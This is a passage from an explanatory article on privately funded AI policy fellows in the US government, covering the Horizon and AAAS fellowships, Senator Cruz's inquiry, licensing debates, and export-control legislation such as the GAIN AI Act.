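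Raji also complained that the network around Open Philanthropy was far better funded and more united than groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Algorithmic Justice League, which had held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights in late September. VentureBeat later interviewed AI and policy leaders and found deep concern about effective altruism's billionaire funding and reach, although some of the same people agreed that longer-term risks belong in the debate. Among effective altruists who discussed Politico's article online, some were annoyed that Venkatasubramanian had asked what the fears about those risks were based on, when the movement had published so much on the question. Others thought it was reasonable to ask about investments, board seats and a marriage.

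By 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, was also attacking this network. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" financed by effective altruists, as Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune. Raji had criticized the movement from the opposite direction, fearing that it would shield AI companies from useful rules.

The sharpest disagreement was over licensing. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley had proposed it in a legislative framework, and Altman had urged Congress to adopt something similar. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench the leading ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine argued the reverse, writing that rules aimed at the most advanced models would put costs specifically on companies with vast resources. He said this would help start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous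 systems and would not need a license.

Levine and Raji were talking about different competitors. Suppose a license costs $10 million and applies only to models above some level of computing power. Levine is right about a start-up that makes small medical models, because it would pay nothing while OpenAI paid $10 million. Raji is right about a start-up that wants to build a model to rival OpenAI's best, which is the kind that threatens OpenAI's position. That start-up would also have to pay $10 million, which might be a large part of its budget but would hardly be noticed at a company with $13 billion from Microsoft.

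A lot therefore depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and whether it stays there. A low threshold would cover the small developers Levine wanted to exempt. A high one would burden only a handful of rich companies, and the main harm to competition would be fewer challengers at the frontier. Someone who thinks frontier models could cause a catastrophe might accept that effect, or even welcome it. Raji would not, because she doubted the danger that was supposed to justify it.

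There is another reason to doubt that licensing was a plan to enrich the funders. Their allies were pushing for it, but a co-founder of Anthropic, the company in which Moskovitz had invested, publicly opposed it. Jack Clark tweeted in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners", though his tweet was not a formal company position and Anthropic would have had to follow whatever Congress passed. The executive who wanted licensing ran OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant but, by Levine's account, held no equity from it.

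Those allies did push for licensing. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a policy network and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet because, RAND's spokesperson said, it was not yet final. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee, and a researcher at another think tank with Open Philanthropy grants also advocated it. This is the article's best evidence that people Open Philanthropy supported were trying to change the law, but none of it involves a Horizon fellow. The closest link is Blumenthal's fellow, and the senator had little need of a fellow to suggest licensing, since Altman was already making the case for it to Congress.

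The Blumenthal and Hawley framework was an outline rather than a finished bill, and the 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a licensing requirement for advanced AI.

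## Later inquiries into whether funded fellows shaped policy

When Politico's first article appeared, nobody had traced a bill to a Horizon fellow. Over the next three years, reporters and a senator looked harder for signs that outside money was shaping AI policy. Several of the people they examined were not Horizon fellows.

### The AAAS fellows and direct company money

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, December 2023) reported on another group of AI fellows in the Senate. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has put scientists in government offices for 50 years. In fall 2023 it added six AI specialists to the more than 270 fellows it had placed that year. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money for the six, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest.

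It is easy to mix up the two groups, because Senators Heinrich and Rounds each had one fellow from AAAS and one from Horizon.

| | AAAS AI fellows | Horizon fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Offices in Congress, late 2023 | Heinrich, Rounds, Wyden, Cassidy, Kelly; Senate Banking Committee | Heinrich, Rounds, Young, Blumenthal; House Science Committee |
| Money from companies | About 35 percent | None, according to fundsforNGOs |
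| Who chose the fellows | AAAS | Open Philanthropy's program, later Horizon |

The idea for the AAAS group came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised that company's chief executive as well as OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS that its next regular class would not start until September 2024, leaving Congress without AI specialists while it was writing AI legislation. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies, and the fellows were at work by October. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative. AAAS said the companies had no say in choosing or placing the fellows, and four of the five companies told Politico much the same. Microsoft declined to comment.

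Tim Stretton of POGO, who had criticized Horizon in October, compared the arrangement to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. His objection is stronger here than it was against Horizon because all five companies sold AI products or the chips that run them, and Congress was considering rules for those products. A Horizon fellow's connection to a comparable interest is less direct, running from Horizon through Good Ventures and Moskovitz to his investment in Anthropic. AAAS could still argue that it was the sponsor and the companies were only its donors, the same argument Horizon needs under the Senate's rules.

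In other respects, philanthropic money is harder to defend than corporate money. Five rival companies that together provide a third of a budget may not want the same law, whereas most of Horizon's early money came from Good Ventures on the advice of Open Philanthropy, which had a settled view of which AI risks mattered most. AAAS also told Politico what share of the money came from companies, while Horizon had not answered a similar question about Open Philanthropy two months earlier.

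Horizon helped pay for the AAAS fellows. Zwetsloot said it gave $150,000 in "leftover general funds" because Congress urgently needed people who understood AI. The gift was less than the average cost of one fellow in Open Philanthropy's first class. But Good Ventures had provided about three quarters of the money Horizon had raised by the end of 2023, so some of Moskovitz's money probably supported the AAAS fellows too. The gift is also some evidence against the idea that Horizon wanted to control who advised Congress, since AAAS chose the fellows.

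Several of the people Bordelon interviewed blamed Congress itself for the problem. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden called outside fellowships an "essential pathway" for underfunded offices, and said Wyden would rather have the money to hire permanent staff. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, said fellows usually leave within a year or two, so offices never build their own expertise.

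TechCongress, the older fellowship program, had tried to reduce the conflict. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was its first funder, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, said it was a "red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. Horizon recruits people for their knowledge of a particular technology, which gives an office more expertise but makes fellows more likely to arrive with strong views about it. Moore also said that two thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third could, partly because of tight budgets.

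Bordelon wrote that the AAAS fellows were helping to shape key lawmakers' approach to AI. The fellows had been in Congress for about two months, and he did not connect any of them to a particular bill.

### Senator Cruz's letters to four agencies

In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked about privately funded staff in the executive branch. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department.

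Cruz started by asking who had done the work required by President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told agencies to take more than 100 actions on AI. In April 2024 the White House said that agencies had completed everything due within 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suggested that staff on loan under the IPA might have done the work.

The announcement made this sound more certain than the letters did. The letter to NSF, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, lists four ways an agency could have met the deadlines: hire more staff, pause other projects, give existing employees extra duties, or bring in fellows. The announcement quotes the same sentence but replaces the first three with an ellipsis, so that agencies "would have had to . . . bring on AI fellows". Axios' *Scoop* on the letters repeated the shortened version. The omitted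 options are quite ordinary, and an agency that gave AI work to existing employees would have needed few new hires. The FTC had no deadlines to meet. According to a footnote in the committee's copy of the FTC letter, the order only encouraged independent agencies to act.

The questions themselves were better than the theory behind them. Cruz asked NSF and the FTC for:

- everyone working there under the IPA or a similar program, with each person's title, office and tasks, and a copy of the loan agreement;
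- the number of people hired for AI work since October 2023, and how much of their time it took;
- the number of existing employees who had taken on AI work, either alongside their old duties or in place of them.

Full answers would have let Cruz test his theory against the alternatives. The loan agreements would have identified the lending organizations, but he did not ask who funded those organizations, so an agreement with Horizon would not have led him to Good Ventures.

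As evidence of outside influence, Cruz cited Politico's October 2023 article and a March 2024 New York Post report. He said the Post had revealed that Moskovitz was using the IPA to pay "his fellows" in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside to advance an "anti-competitive agenda".

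Cruz's conclusion does not follow from what he cited. Horizon fellows work for Horizon, not for Moskovitz, and Horizon had other large donors by then. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook but left it in 2008. His most relevant tie to an AI company was his investment in Anthropic, which the letters to NSF and the FTC don't mention. Even counting that investment, a gift from one of Anthropic's investors to a charity is not a payment by Anthropic, let alone by "companies." Cruz also needed an example of a fellow helping Anthropic against its competitors, but neither letter describes anything a fellow did. His other main example, Eric Schmidt, had paid for associates to work in the White House science office, but he was no longer chief executive of Google.

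Cruz's case about secrecy was much stronger. The letters cite GAO's finding that agencies don't have to tell OPM about staff on loan, and Congress can hardly judge the arrangement without a count. His claim that the loans give agencies talent "at no cost" was too broad, because the agencies GAO studied usually repaid the lender, but it was probably right for Horizon fellows.

Most of the letters also went to agencies where Horizon fellows were unlikely to be found. Of the four agencies, only the Commerce Department was among those where Politico or, by Cruz's account, the Post had reported fellows. Cruz probably chose agencies that his committee oversees. NSF had asked for money to help support 1,630 people on IPA loans, but it has long borrowed university scientists to help run its grant programs, so that number is weak evidence about AI staffing.

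The agencies had until July 15, two weeks after the date of the letters, to respond. Committee staff had already asked NSF and the FTC questions and received no answer. It is unclear whether any of the four agencies replied to Cruz. The Washington Examiner mentioned no replies when it wrote about the letters in April 2026, and Cruz's office did not respond to its request for comment. Axios had reported that the inquiry could grow if Republicans won the Senate in November 2024. They won, and Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, the same month the administration he was investigating left office.

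### Export controls and the GAIN AI Act

The most specific claims about Horizon fellows concern export controls, the rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner pointed out that many effective altruists support these rules, and it found two Horizon fellows who had worked on them. Its evidence came from profiles Horizon had published. According to one, a fellow with the House Foreign Affairs Committee had done work "supporting export controls". The other described a fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, who had studied whether export controls could reduce risks from combining AI and biology. Both fellows received offers to stay in government.

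This is better evidence than Politico had, because it comes from Horizon and describes what particular fellows did. But both offices work on export controls anyway, since the bureau administers them and the committee handles the laws behind them. "Supporting" might mean that the fellow argued for stricter controls or only helped colleagues who handled the subject. The Examiner did not identify a rule that came out differently because of either fellow.

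The Examiner also noted that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and then, in August 2025, introduced the GAIN AI Act. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also worked with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

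The Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the annual defense bill. Nvidia opposed the act, and Congress left it out of the final version in December 2025. In October 2026, three other export control bills had a chance of getting into the next defense bill.

The order of events does not show that the fellow caused the bill. Host offices choose their fellows, and a senator who already plans to legislate on chips has good reason to want someone who understands them. Banks was a critic of China well before Horizon existed. Warren's office worked on the same letters, and the Examiner does not say that she had a Horizon fellow. Horizon had also placed 15 fellows in congressional offices by the Examiner's count, presumably in offices more interested in technology than most, so it would be surprising if none of those members had introduced a bill about AI. An early draft by the fellow would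 be much better evidence of influence, as would a sign that Banks changed his mind after the fellow arrived.

If such a draft turned up and the fellow had written every word of the bill, it would prove that a Horizon fellow influenced legislation, as Senate aides normally do, but not that a donor had. Proving donor influence would require evidence that the fellow wrote something different because of who was paying, or that the program had picked the fellow for holding the right view. Selection is the more plausible route because the first two classes applied under criteria that favored Open Philanthropy's priorities, though the Examiner does not say which class Banks's fellow belonged to.

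The bill's content doesn't show whether effective altruists influenced it, either. Priority for American buyers could have helped Anthropic, which buys a great deal of computing power and had urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. But people who worry mainly about China's military also wanted tighter controls, so a senator could have ended up with the same bill with or without help from effective altruists.

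Horizon told the Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organizations entirely determine what fellows work on. The first statement is about Horizon, so it could be true whatever Banks's fellow did. The second is probably too strong if it means that fellows have no influence. For example, a senator can decide to restrict chip sales and leave an aide to work out which chips the restriction covers, and that choice may matter a lot.

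The Examiner counted nine fellows placed in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had also taken Horizon fellows. These placements are good evidence against the idea that Horizon works for one party, but weaker evidence against the idea that it promotes particular policies, because anyone who wanted Congress to pass export controls would want support from both parties.

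### A White House adviser on loan from Georgetown

In April 2026 the Examiner published documents about Ben Buchanan, who had helped design the Biden administration's limits on chip exports. Buchanan was not a Horizon fellow. He was working at CSET, the Georgetown think tank, when its founder, Jason Matheny, brought him into the White House under the IPA. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

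Unlike Horizon's fellows, then, Buchanan was paid with public money. The Examiner based its case on his background. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which later defended the export controls. But Anthropic's letter to the Trump administration dates from 2025, when the controls were already in place, so it is not evidence that the company had asked for them. Buchanan said that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Examiner cautioned that his ties to CSET did not mean that CSET's donors had dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

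Reimbursement would fix the problem with Horizon fellows if the problem is their outside salaries, but it would change very little if the problem is that a few donors support a large share of the people who know about AI policy.

### The attacks of 2026 and the shortage of staff

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name, after leading figures in AI called for slower development. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, by then a former White House AI adviser, again accused groups linked to the movement of pushing for rules that would hold America back. Forlini (2026) described the administration's attacks in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* as part of an effort to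 prevent AI regulation.

Scribner's article mentions Open Philanthropy but not Horizon, and the attacks added no evidence about what fellows had done. They could still make a Republican office hesitate to take a fellow from an organization that began with Open Philanthropy's money, even if the fellow has no interest in effective altruism. However, the administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, once sat on Horizon's board, and the Rutgers listing shows that Horizon is still recruiting for government posts.

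The shortage that fellowships were meant to relieve persisted. Irwin (2026) reported in Transformer that in October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such person. He called the post a fellowship, but he was recruiting for it himself. In most offices, an aide covered AI along with other subjects, and much of the technical knowledge came from committee staff.
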